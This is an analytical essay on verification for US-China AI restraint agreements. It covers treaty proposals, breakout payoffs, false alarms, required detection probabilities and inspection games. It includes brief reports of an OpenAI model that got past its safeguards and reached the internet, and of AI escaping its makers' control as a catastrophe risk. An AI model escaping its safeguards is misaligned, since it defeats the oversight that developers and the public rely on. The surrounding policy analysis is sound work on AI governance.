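# How accurate verification must be for AI restraint agreements to hold

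## AI restraint agreements and the two errors of verification

In an AI restraint agreement, AI developers or states agree to limit, slow or pause specified AI development. People who propose such agreements usually fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, or that a race between countries will leave no time to make those systems safe. At the end of 2026, no such agreement binds the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Part of the reason is distrust, since each government would have to hold back while being able to observe only some of what the other does.

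### What an agreement could limit

The narrowest agreements would limit individual training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. A treaty can set a maximum size for a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. A wider agreement would also restrict capability research, because a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations. The widest would stop all frontier development, which is any work to surpass the most capable existing systems, but would let people keep using the models they already had.

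Whatever an agreement limits, inspectors usually start with the chips. A frontier model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them, track them from the factory and look for the electricity they draw. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on rules for chip-intensive training because verification looks relatively tractable there. Research is much harder to detect, since a new training method can exist only in one person's head, and people who want to restrict such work fall back on interviews and whistleblowers.

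*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from November 2025. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) safe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is deliberately low enough to forbid a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimates they cite. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored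 facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and that advances in AI could weaken it before anyone adopts it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a different scheme, Plan A. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research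 is open to view.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for speed limits. One of them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would bind only American companies. For China, Amodei recommends international coordination on safety and continued export controls on chips.

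### What states and companies have agreed

Governments have agreed to far less than any of this. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both a day later, under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and Washington had published no account as of 20 November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip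 War*.

None of these undertakings limits a training run or a research programme. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, but two states can do that and still race. Competition over hardware sharpened in the same week, when the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to further tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. When asked about pacing in September, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "threat narratives". In an interview with The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao read that as a reply to the framing and not as a position on any particular mechanism.

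Companies have made pledges, mostly about their own conduct. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls and audits. They use the word "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and work out standards, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Anthropic went further. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused most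 training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got past its safeguards and reached the internet. These steps slow the companies' own work, but each is unilateral, and the company that took it can reverse it.

Everything else is still a proposal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. American legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects it could move once Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a joint group of American and Chinese experts, describes several approaches to verification, using mechanisms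 that vary in maturity. No government has yet agreed to let a rival use these mechanisms.

### Why each side would cheat

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, holds that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Even if the political will for a restraint agreement appeared, this pressure would remain after signing and tempt the parties to cheat. The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma.

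Each of two states either pauses or advances in secret. Gan gives four letters to what a state can get out of this:

| A state's own choice | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | C: mutual restraint | S: waiting while the rival advances |
| Advance | T: an unanswered breakout | R: an open race |

A breakout is secret development in violation of the agreement, meant to gain an advantage before the other side responds. Gan assumes that both states rank the outcomes in the order T > C > R > S. Each state most prefers its own unanswered breakout (T), which wins it strategic control. Mutual restraint (C) comes second, ahead of an open race (R, which is "reward" in the textbook version), because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves the cost of development, while neither side loses ground. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival breaks out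 (S).

If its rival pauses, a government gets T by advancing and C by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets R by advancing and S by pausing. Advancing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so the two end up in a race that both like less than a mutual pause. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, but monitoring can, because a state that cheats then risks the other side finding out and restarting its own programme, which would leave the cheater with R instead of T.

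This ordering is a disputable assumption. A government that shared the outlook of Scher and colleagues might think that a breakout to superintelligence would kill its own citizens along with everyone else. That government would value T less than C and have no wish to cheat. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will. Verification still matters, because a government cannot read its rival's beliefs and may race out of fear. Baker allows for either game and expects weak monitoring to do damage in both, because it deters less, gives states a reason to break out before the other side does, and makes a breakout harder to stop. The prisoner's dilemma is more demanding, since monitoring has to overcome a desire to cheat as well as suspicion, so it is the safer case to design for.

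### Missed violations and false alarms

Monitors collect evidence about a state's conduct and then decide whether it adds up to a violation. A decision against the state is a finding. The state is either cheating or complying, and the monitors either reach a finding or do not, which makes four cases:

| | Finding | No finding |
|---|---|---|
| The state is cheating | Detection (probability p) | Missed violation (probability 1 − p) |
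| The state is complying | False alarm (probability f) | Correct clearance (probability 1 − f) |

The detection probability, p, is the chance that a violation leads to a finding in time to respond. A finding that arrives after the cheater has secured its advantage counts as a miss, even if the evidence is solid. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that monitors find a compliant state in violation over a stated period. Monitors might miss a forbidden training run if a state spreads it over many small, uninspected sites. They might also raise a false alarm over a data centre that only serves customers, because its power use looks like training, and the compliant state would then have to prove its innocence.

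Each row of the table has its own probability, and neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose an inspectorate advertises that it detects 90 per cent of violations. If its false-alarm probability is 1 per cent a year, a compliant state has about a 3 per cent chance of a wrongful finding in the course of a three-year pause. If the probability is 5 per cent a month, and one month's errors are independent of the next, the chance is about 84 per cent. With two compliant states under watch, the chance that at least one of them suffers a wrongful finding is above 97 per cent. The advertised figure is 90 per cent in every one of these cases. (The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.)

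Detection probability alone is a poor measure of a verification system, because a system that always accuses has a detection probability of 100 per cent but destroys the agreement at the first review. The share of correct verdicts is no better, because where cheating is rare, a monitor who never accuses anyone is nearly always right.

False alarms also undermine deterrence, which depends on how much cheating raises a state's chance of being found in violation. Suppose monitors decide by tossing a coin. They catch half of all violations, but they also accuse half of the states that comply. Complying therefore does nothing to reduce a state's risk of punishment, and a state that isn't accused gets T if it cheats but only C if it complies, so it cheats.

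### A pause between two states

In a simple case of Gan's model, two states agree to pause frontier development for 36 months while their safety research continues. The leader starts six months ahead. The states settle in advance how intensively to monitor each other, and both pay for the monitoring. Each then complies or secretly advances. If a finding exposes a breakout in time, the state that kept the agreement restarts its programme and the two return to an open race, worth R to each. If no finding comes in time, the cheater gets T and the state that waited gets S. The threat to restart is believable because R is better than S, so a government that knows its rival is advancing does better by racing than by waiting. The payoff values (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control behind them.

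In Gan's model, monitors may miss a breakout but never accuse a compliant state, so a pause between two compliant states cannot break down over an accusation. Real inspectors, working from evidence such as power readings and shipping records, will sometimes accuse a state wrongly. A false accusation can trigger the promise to restart that was meant to deter violations, and so push two compliant states into the race they signed the agreement to avoid. How likely must monitors be to detect a violation in time, and how rarely may they accuse a compliant state, if both states are to keep preferring the pause?

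## Deciding which violations matter and what a cheater gains

An inspectorate's promise to detect 90 per cent of violations means little unless it specifies which violations. Satellites may well find a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips, which draws as much electricity as a small city, but a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary office building. Inspectors could therefore catch nearly every large violation but almost no small ones. Time also matters, because inspectors with little chance of finding a site within a month may have a good chance within two years. So whoever sets the standard has to specify how large a violation inspectors must catch, how soon, and what would happen if they missed it.

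Nuclear inspectors have worked from such a specification for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The agency also has timeliness goals, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for material still inside spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

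The United States used a looser test for Soviet missiles. In 1988 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Gan notes that a 1989 US assessment of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear arms then under negotiation, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. The significance of a violation depends on what both sides already have. A few hidden missiles would have changed little between two countries with thousands of warheads each, but they would transform the position of a state that had none.

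AI has no agreed threshold like the 8 kilograms, and the American test suits it better. A secret model matters if it puts the cheater ahead of a rival that has stopped advancing, and that depends on how capable the rival's AI was when it stopped.

### How much hidden computing power would matter

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, a cheater would need roughly this many hidden chips to reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, or to go beyond it:

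| Size of the secret run | Finished in 6 months | Finished in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the treaty's limit) | 160 chips | 26 chips |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 630 chips | 110 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 chips | 2,600 chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 chips | 26,000 chips |

A patient cheater can therefore hide a much smaller site. The 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored would take about five years to reach the limit. But a run just above the limit, using the methods of early 2025, would break the treaty without changing the strategic position, because both countries already have stronger models. To overtake a frozen frontier, the cheater would need a far larger run or a long series of experiments that led to better methods.

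Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so four times as many chips only double the pace. If that is right, a secret programme with one hundredth of a country's research chips would move at a tenth of the normal speed. It would make about five weeks' worth of normal progress in a year, which is probably too little to matter. With a quarter of the chips it would move at half speed, and two years of cheating would produce as much progress as a year of open work. An inspectorate that accepted these figures could ignore very small sites and concentrate on those with a substantial share of a country's chips.

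Any such figure will become outdated as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued through a 36-month pause, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would achieve what took more than 2 × 10^25 at the start. A ban on algorithmic research would slow this progress to the extent that it could be enforced. The IAEA doesn't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb isn't falling in the same way. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that computations below an initial threshold could eventually become dangerous, and they want states to keep monitoring and renegotiating the thresholds. But lowering an AI threshold brings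 more ordinary computing under suspicion.

### What a cheater gains in the example

Once the parties know which violation they fear, they can ask how much a state would gain by committing it. In Gan's example, each of two countries values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both develop AI or both pause, each expects half the control. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value to both countries. Its probability is 0.1 if neither country develops AI, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do. Whether or not a catastrophe follows, developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

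To find each payoff, multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by what the country would then have, and subtract its cost:

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C: mutual restraint | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: an unanswered breakout | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: an open race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Compared with mutual restraint, a cheater gains 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) if it succeeds and loses 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) if its rival finds out in time. The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on these two differences.

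All these values are illustrative, since no evidence fixes them, and the result depends mostly on the value of control. If a government valued control below 2 and the other values stayed the same, it would not want to cheat, while at 10 a successful breakout would gain it 2.8. Nobody knows how much Washington or Beijing would value control, and neither has much reason to tell the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a similar table with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) They present the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favour racing, and reject it. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, because it is more dangerous than its supporters admit and the winner may not be able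 to dominate the loser.

### When a state has no reason to cheat

The example can be used to test such objections. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | T | C | R | S | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A breakout brings only half the control | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Pausing is better whatever the rival does |
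| A lone breakout is as dangerous as a race | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| Pausing costs 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 | The agreement is worth nothing |

Even in Gan's model, a breakout might not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. Ideas that spread from the leader initially accounted for 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and once the follower is in front it has nobody to learn from. So the payoff of 3.2 makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side reaches top-expert AI. With the example's other numbers, a breakout is tempting only to a state that expects it to bring more than 78 per cent of control.

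If a breakout would give the cheater between 78 and about 88 per cent of control, the cheater gains by breaking the agreement, but the other country does better by waiting than by joining a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is then a bluff, and finding the violation won't help.

The third row covers catastrophes that would also harm the cheater. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several, including an AI that escapes its makers' control and a preventive war started by a frightened rival. The original values already include a 0.2 chance of catastrophe when one government breaks out alone. Once a government puts that chance above 0.34, it prefers mutual restraint to its own unanswered breakout, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. With the numbers in the third row and no monitoring at all, a government would do better to pause as long as it was at least two-thirds confident that its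 rival was pausing too, so verification would only have to provide that confidence. But this requires both governments to believe in the danger. If only one does, verification must still be accurate enough to deter the other.

More danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those from the model's simulations, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance. Mutual restraint is then extremely valuable, but racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing. No amount of monitoring deters a cheater who knows this. In Gan's calculation, the leader's threat to resume racing becomes believable 6.1 months into the pause, when safety research has made a race easier to survive.

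An agreement can also be worthless however well the parties verify it. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race: 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A government that put the loss from delay at 1.7 instead of 0.2 would gain nothing by signing. Some people think delay is that harmful. Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them, argue that AGI would speed up growth and cure diseases, and that researchers must study more capable models before they can make them safe. Better inspections would not change their minds, because they object to the pause itself.

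### How an agreement's design changes the gain

The parties can also write the agreement so that a cheater gains less. Aarne and Petrie study this for a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses.

In their model, a violation restarts the race once the other side detects it, and the cheater has some chance w of winning. Restraint is worth 1, winning is worth v, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability k, neither side gains from cheating first as long as

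v × (1 − k) × w < 1.

With v = 1.5 and k = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If states value winning at 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent. When k is above 1 − 1/v (a third, for v = 1.5), cheating is worse than complying even if the cheater is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as 1/v, which does not follow from their inequality. They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to a catastrophe, and counting both as 0 can make cheating look less attractive than it is.

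The cheater's head start is what matters in this model. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements to be more stable when chips only report forbidden work than when they block it, even though blocking looks safer. If one country secretly learns to defeat the block, its rival's chips stay locked even after the cheating is discovered, and the cheater's lead grows while the rival works out how to unlock them. If the chips only report, the rival can start training at once. Reporting would be less stable if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025. The drawback of reporting is that both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race.

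In Gan's example, a cheater who is caught gets a payoff of 1.0, assuming that the two countries return to the race as equals. If the cheater kept a head start that gave it an expected 75 per cent share of control, it would get 1.6 instead, so the punishment would be milder. Its victim would get only 0.4 by racing, less than the 0.6 from waiting, and would have no reason to restart. Restarting makes sense in this example only while the victim can expect more than a third of control. To meet Nitze's standard of detection "in time to respond", the violation would therefore have to be found before the cheater's expected share passes two-thirds.

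Another approach is to make compliance more valuable. Gan considers an agreement that commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulations, this commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the example's risk of 0.1 raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the gain from cheating from 0.7 to 0.6. T does not change, because a state that breaks out also leaves the safety programme.

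### Experiments with an AI race

All these calculations assume that governments choose the option with the largest payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people actually choose. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

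Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and the two groups differed by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Before collecting the data, the experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation above the others. But the experimenters added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

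The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that accounts for the player's first move and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that does not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that the opponent's behaviour matters is much stronger. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

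This is weak evidence about governments. The players risked a few pounds, saw every move their opponent made, and had no agreement to break. A setback hurt only the winner, but a real catastrophe would strike both sides. The experimenters also set the payoffs, so the results cannot show how much a government wants control. Still, they somewhat support the worry that one side's visible cheating provokes the other. If that holds for states, a false report of cheating might provoke them too.

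*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. Humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but about half of its games fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified. Human players showed all eleven patterns, while most models kept to a few.

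It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report the same full test for the seven models they compared with humans. The models' choices also depended on their instructions. Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An official who used such a model to simulate a rival government could therefore get a cautious or a reckless opponent by changing a sentence in the prompt.

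## Calculating the detection probability that deters cheating

A secret breakout is a gamble for a government. In Gan's illustrative example, compared with mutual restraint, the government gains 0.7 if the other side does not find out in time and loses 1.5 if it does. If monitors never accused an honest state, the gamble would break even at a detection probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent, which matches Gan's figure. But complying is also a gamble, because monitors may wrongly accuse a state that complies.

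### The break-even point

Suppose that each state decides once, at the start of a pause, whether to comply, and that any finding, true or false, returns both sides to an open race. A state whose rival complies can then expect these payoffs:

| Choice | Without a finding | With a finding | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | C | R | (1 − f)C + fR |
| Cheat | T | R | (1 − p)T + pR |

Subtract R from both expected payoffs, and complying is at least as good as cheating if

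(1 − f)(C − R) ≥ (1 − p)(T − R),

or, rearranged,

p ≥ 1 − (1 − f)(C − R)/(T − R).

In the example, C − R is 1.5 and T − R is 2.2, which gives:

| False-alarm probability (f) | Value of complying | Detection probability needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 32% |
| 10% | 2.35 | 39% |
| 30% | 2.05 | 52% |

False alarms weaken deterrence because they lower the reward for honesty, as the middle column shows, while a cheater's expected payoff still depends only on p. Monitors therefore have to catch more cheating to deter it. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the false-alarm probability requires an increase of about 7 points in the detection probability.

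These false-alarm probabilities cover the whole pause. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a month gives a compliant state a 30 per cent chance of a wrongful finding within 36 months, which would raise the required detection probability from 32 to 52 per cent.

Monitors may also wrongly accuse the rival. A false accusation would restart the race whether or not the first state had cheated, so the risk of one reduces the advantage over a race by the same proportion in both cases. The required p therefore stays the same if the two states' errors are independent, but the agreement becomes less valuable. With f at 30 per cent, two compliant states have only a 49 per cent chance of completing the pause, and signing is worth about 1.7 to each of them before they pay for monitoring, which is still more than the 1.0 from an open race.

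*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives a condition of the same form, but allows a state to lose less from a wrongful accusation than from a correct one. Suppose a wrongly accused state could clear its name in time to avoid half of its loss. At a false-alarm probability of 30 per cent, the required detection probability would drop from 52 to 42 per cent. A good appeals procedure can therefore make up for some weakness in detection, as long as guilty states cannot use it to escape.

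The p in the condition has to be the detection probability for the route a cheater would take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a verification system's overall detection probability at roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational cheater looks for the place where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would find 90 per cent of secret training runs in declared data centres but only 20 per cent of those in undeclared ones, then 20 per cent is the figure to compare with 32 per cent. This is an approximation, because the weakest route may be too expensive to use, and a cheater might combine small violations along several routes, which could make detection more or less likely.

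Nobody can measure the payoffs that determine the required detection probability, so it helps to see how much the requirement changes under different values. If both governments valued full control at 10 instead of 4, the required detection probability with no false alarms would be 54 per cent. Even at higher values, it would stay below 70 per cent as long as the example's other numbers held, because a government that cares more about control also has more to lose from a dangerous race. The requirement also rises if a cheater keeps some of its head start after being caught. With full control valued at 4, a caught cheater that could still expect two-thirds of control, the most it could hold before its victim gave up the race, would get 1.4 instead of 1.0, and monitors would need to detect 39 per cent of breakouts.

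### Deterrence and assurance

At the 32 per cent threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan notes that a party may prefer to start from the success rate it is willing to tolerate. If that is 5 per cent, monitors must detect 95 per cent of breakouts in time. The lower standard is enough for deterrence, meaning that cheating isn't worthwhile, but a party needs the higher one for assurance that a breakout would probably fail if a government attempted it.

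Deterrence depends on the cheater's payoffs. S, the payoff of a state that waits while its rival advances, appears nowhere in the condition, although the potential victim may care about it more than anything else. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will cheat whatever the incentives, and leave false alarms aside. This is what signing is worth to that government, compared with 1.0 for an open race:

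| Payoff from an unanswered breakout by the rival (S) | 32% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the example) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| −20 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

With the example's payoffs, better detection adds almost nothing, because losing to a breakout is only 0.4 worse than racing. A government that regards foreign domination as a disaster, with a payoff of −20, would refuse to sign at a detection probability of 32 per cent and accept at 95 per cent. Its rival's temptation to cheat is the same in both rows, so two governments could agree on how to deter a breakout and still disagree about whether the agreement was safe to sign.

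The case for assurance is strongest if one successful breakout could never be undone. A tax authority can set penalties by average behaviour because it will catch some evaders next year, but a state that has lost control of its future cannot correct the mistake later. Deterrence also assumes that governments weigh probabilities and payoffs, and that outsiders can estimate those payoffs. A faction or an intelligence service might start a secret programme that a careful government would reject. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose the unsafe option equally often at two very different levels of risk. This is weak evidence about governments, but it gives no reason to trust a standard set exactly at the break-even point.

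*The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* describes a way to assess a treaty from this wary point of view by treating the inspection terms as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiators can use the value of that game, called the upper risk, to compare proposals.

One argument for relying on deterrence is that no rational government would attempt a breakout if detection were slightly above the threshold, even though about 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. The overall danger is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If a government puts the chance of an attempt at 10 per cent, monitors who detect half of all breakouts hold the danger to 5 per cent. Refusing to sign can also have irreversible consequences. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 in an open race and 0.1 under mutual restraint. A government that holds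 out for 95 per cent detection and fails to get it therefore accepts the higher risk. Seymour Melman made a similar argument about disarmament, judging that the security gained from relaxing the arms race was well worth the risk that some evasion would succeed.

Assurance may also cost more than the agreement is worth. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to the rate at which it would expose a violation. If each side has 12 months to respond to a breakout, detecting 32 per cent of breakouts costs each country 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. Detecting 95 per cent would cost 6.7. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would detect only 49 per cent. These costs, like the payoffs, are illustrative, and cheaper technology would lower them. Even then, each halving of the chance that a breakout goes undetected would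 cost as much as the one before, so each extra percentage point of detection would cost more than the last.

### When inspection is a choice

So far, the detection probability has been a fixed feature of the agreement. But inspections take money and effort, and a government that trusts its rival may stop carrying them out. An inspection game models this problem. One party decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to inspect.

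The mathematician Melvin Dresher wrote one of the first inspection games for the RAND Corporation in 1962. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, he asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests under a test ban. Von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspected party in Dresher's game can count the inspector's visits and cheats at most once. He credits the game theorist Michael Maschler with the next important change, in the 1960s. Dresher's game was zero-sum, but Maschler recognised that an inspector would rather see a state comply than catch it cheating, because a violation means that the inspection system has failed.

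A single period of the pause can serve as a small inspection game of this kind. One state complies and decides whether to inspect the other. An inspection costs 0.05, catches 80 per cent of violations and never produces a false alarm. If it catches a violation, both states go back to racing. The inspecting state's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
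|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 2.45, 2.50 | 0.87, 1.44 |
| Do not inspect | 2.50, 2.50 | 0.60, 3.20 |

No cell is stable. If the first state always inspects, the other does best to comply. But inspecting a state that complies wastes 0.05, so the first state stops. The other then does best to cheat, which makes inspections worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each state chooses at random and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities.

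The other state is indifferent between complying and cheating when its chance of detection is 32 per cent. Since an inspection catches 80 per cent of violations, the first state must inspect in 0.32 / 0.8, or about 40 per cent, of periods. The cheating rate follows from the first state's choice of whether to inspect. Catching a cheater raises the first state's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, a gain of 0.4, but each inspection lowers that payoff by 0.05. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile only if the other state cheats with a probability of at least 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.4), or about 16 per cent.

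In general, if sensitivity is the share of violations that an inspection catches,

inspection rate = (T − C) / (sensitivity × (T − R)),

cheating rate = inspection cost / (sensitivity × (R − S)).

The first formula uses the inspected state's payoffs and the second uses the inspecting state's. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a similar pair for an inspector who collects a fine from offenders. In both pairs, sensitivity is in the denominator of each formula, so more reliable inspections lower both the inspection rate and the cheating rate. If inspections caught 95 per cent of violations instead of 80, the inspecting state would inspect in about 33 per cent of periods, down from 40, and the inspected state would cheat in about 13 per cent, down from 16.

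Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, calls results like this paradoxes of information: the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. The inspecting state needs only enough inspections to keep its rival undecided about whether to cheat, and better technology lets it reach that point with fewer. A cheater's overall chance of detection is 32 per cent with either technology. A new sensor would not raise that chance unless negotiators also stopped the parties from cutting back on inspections.

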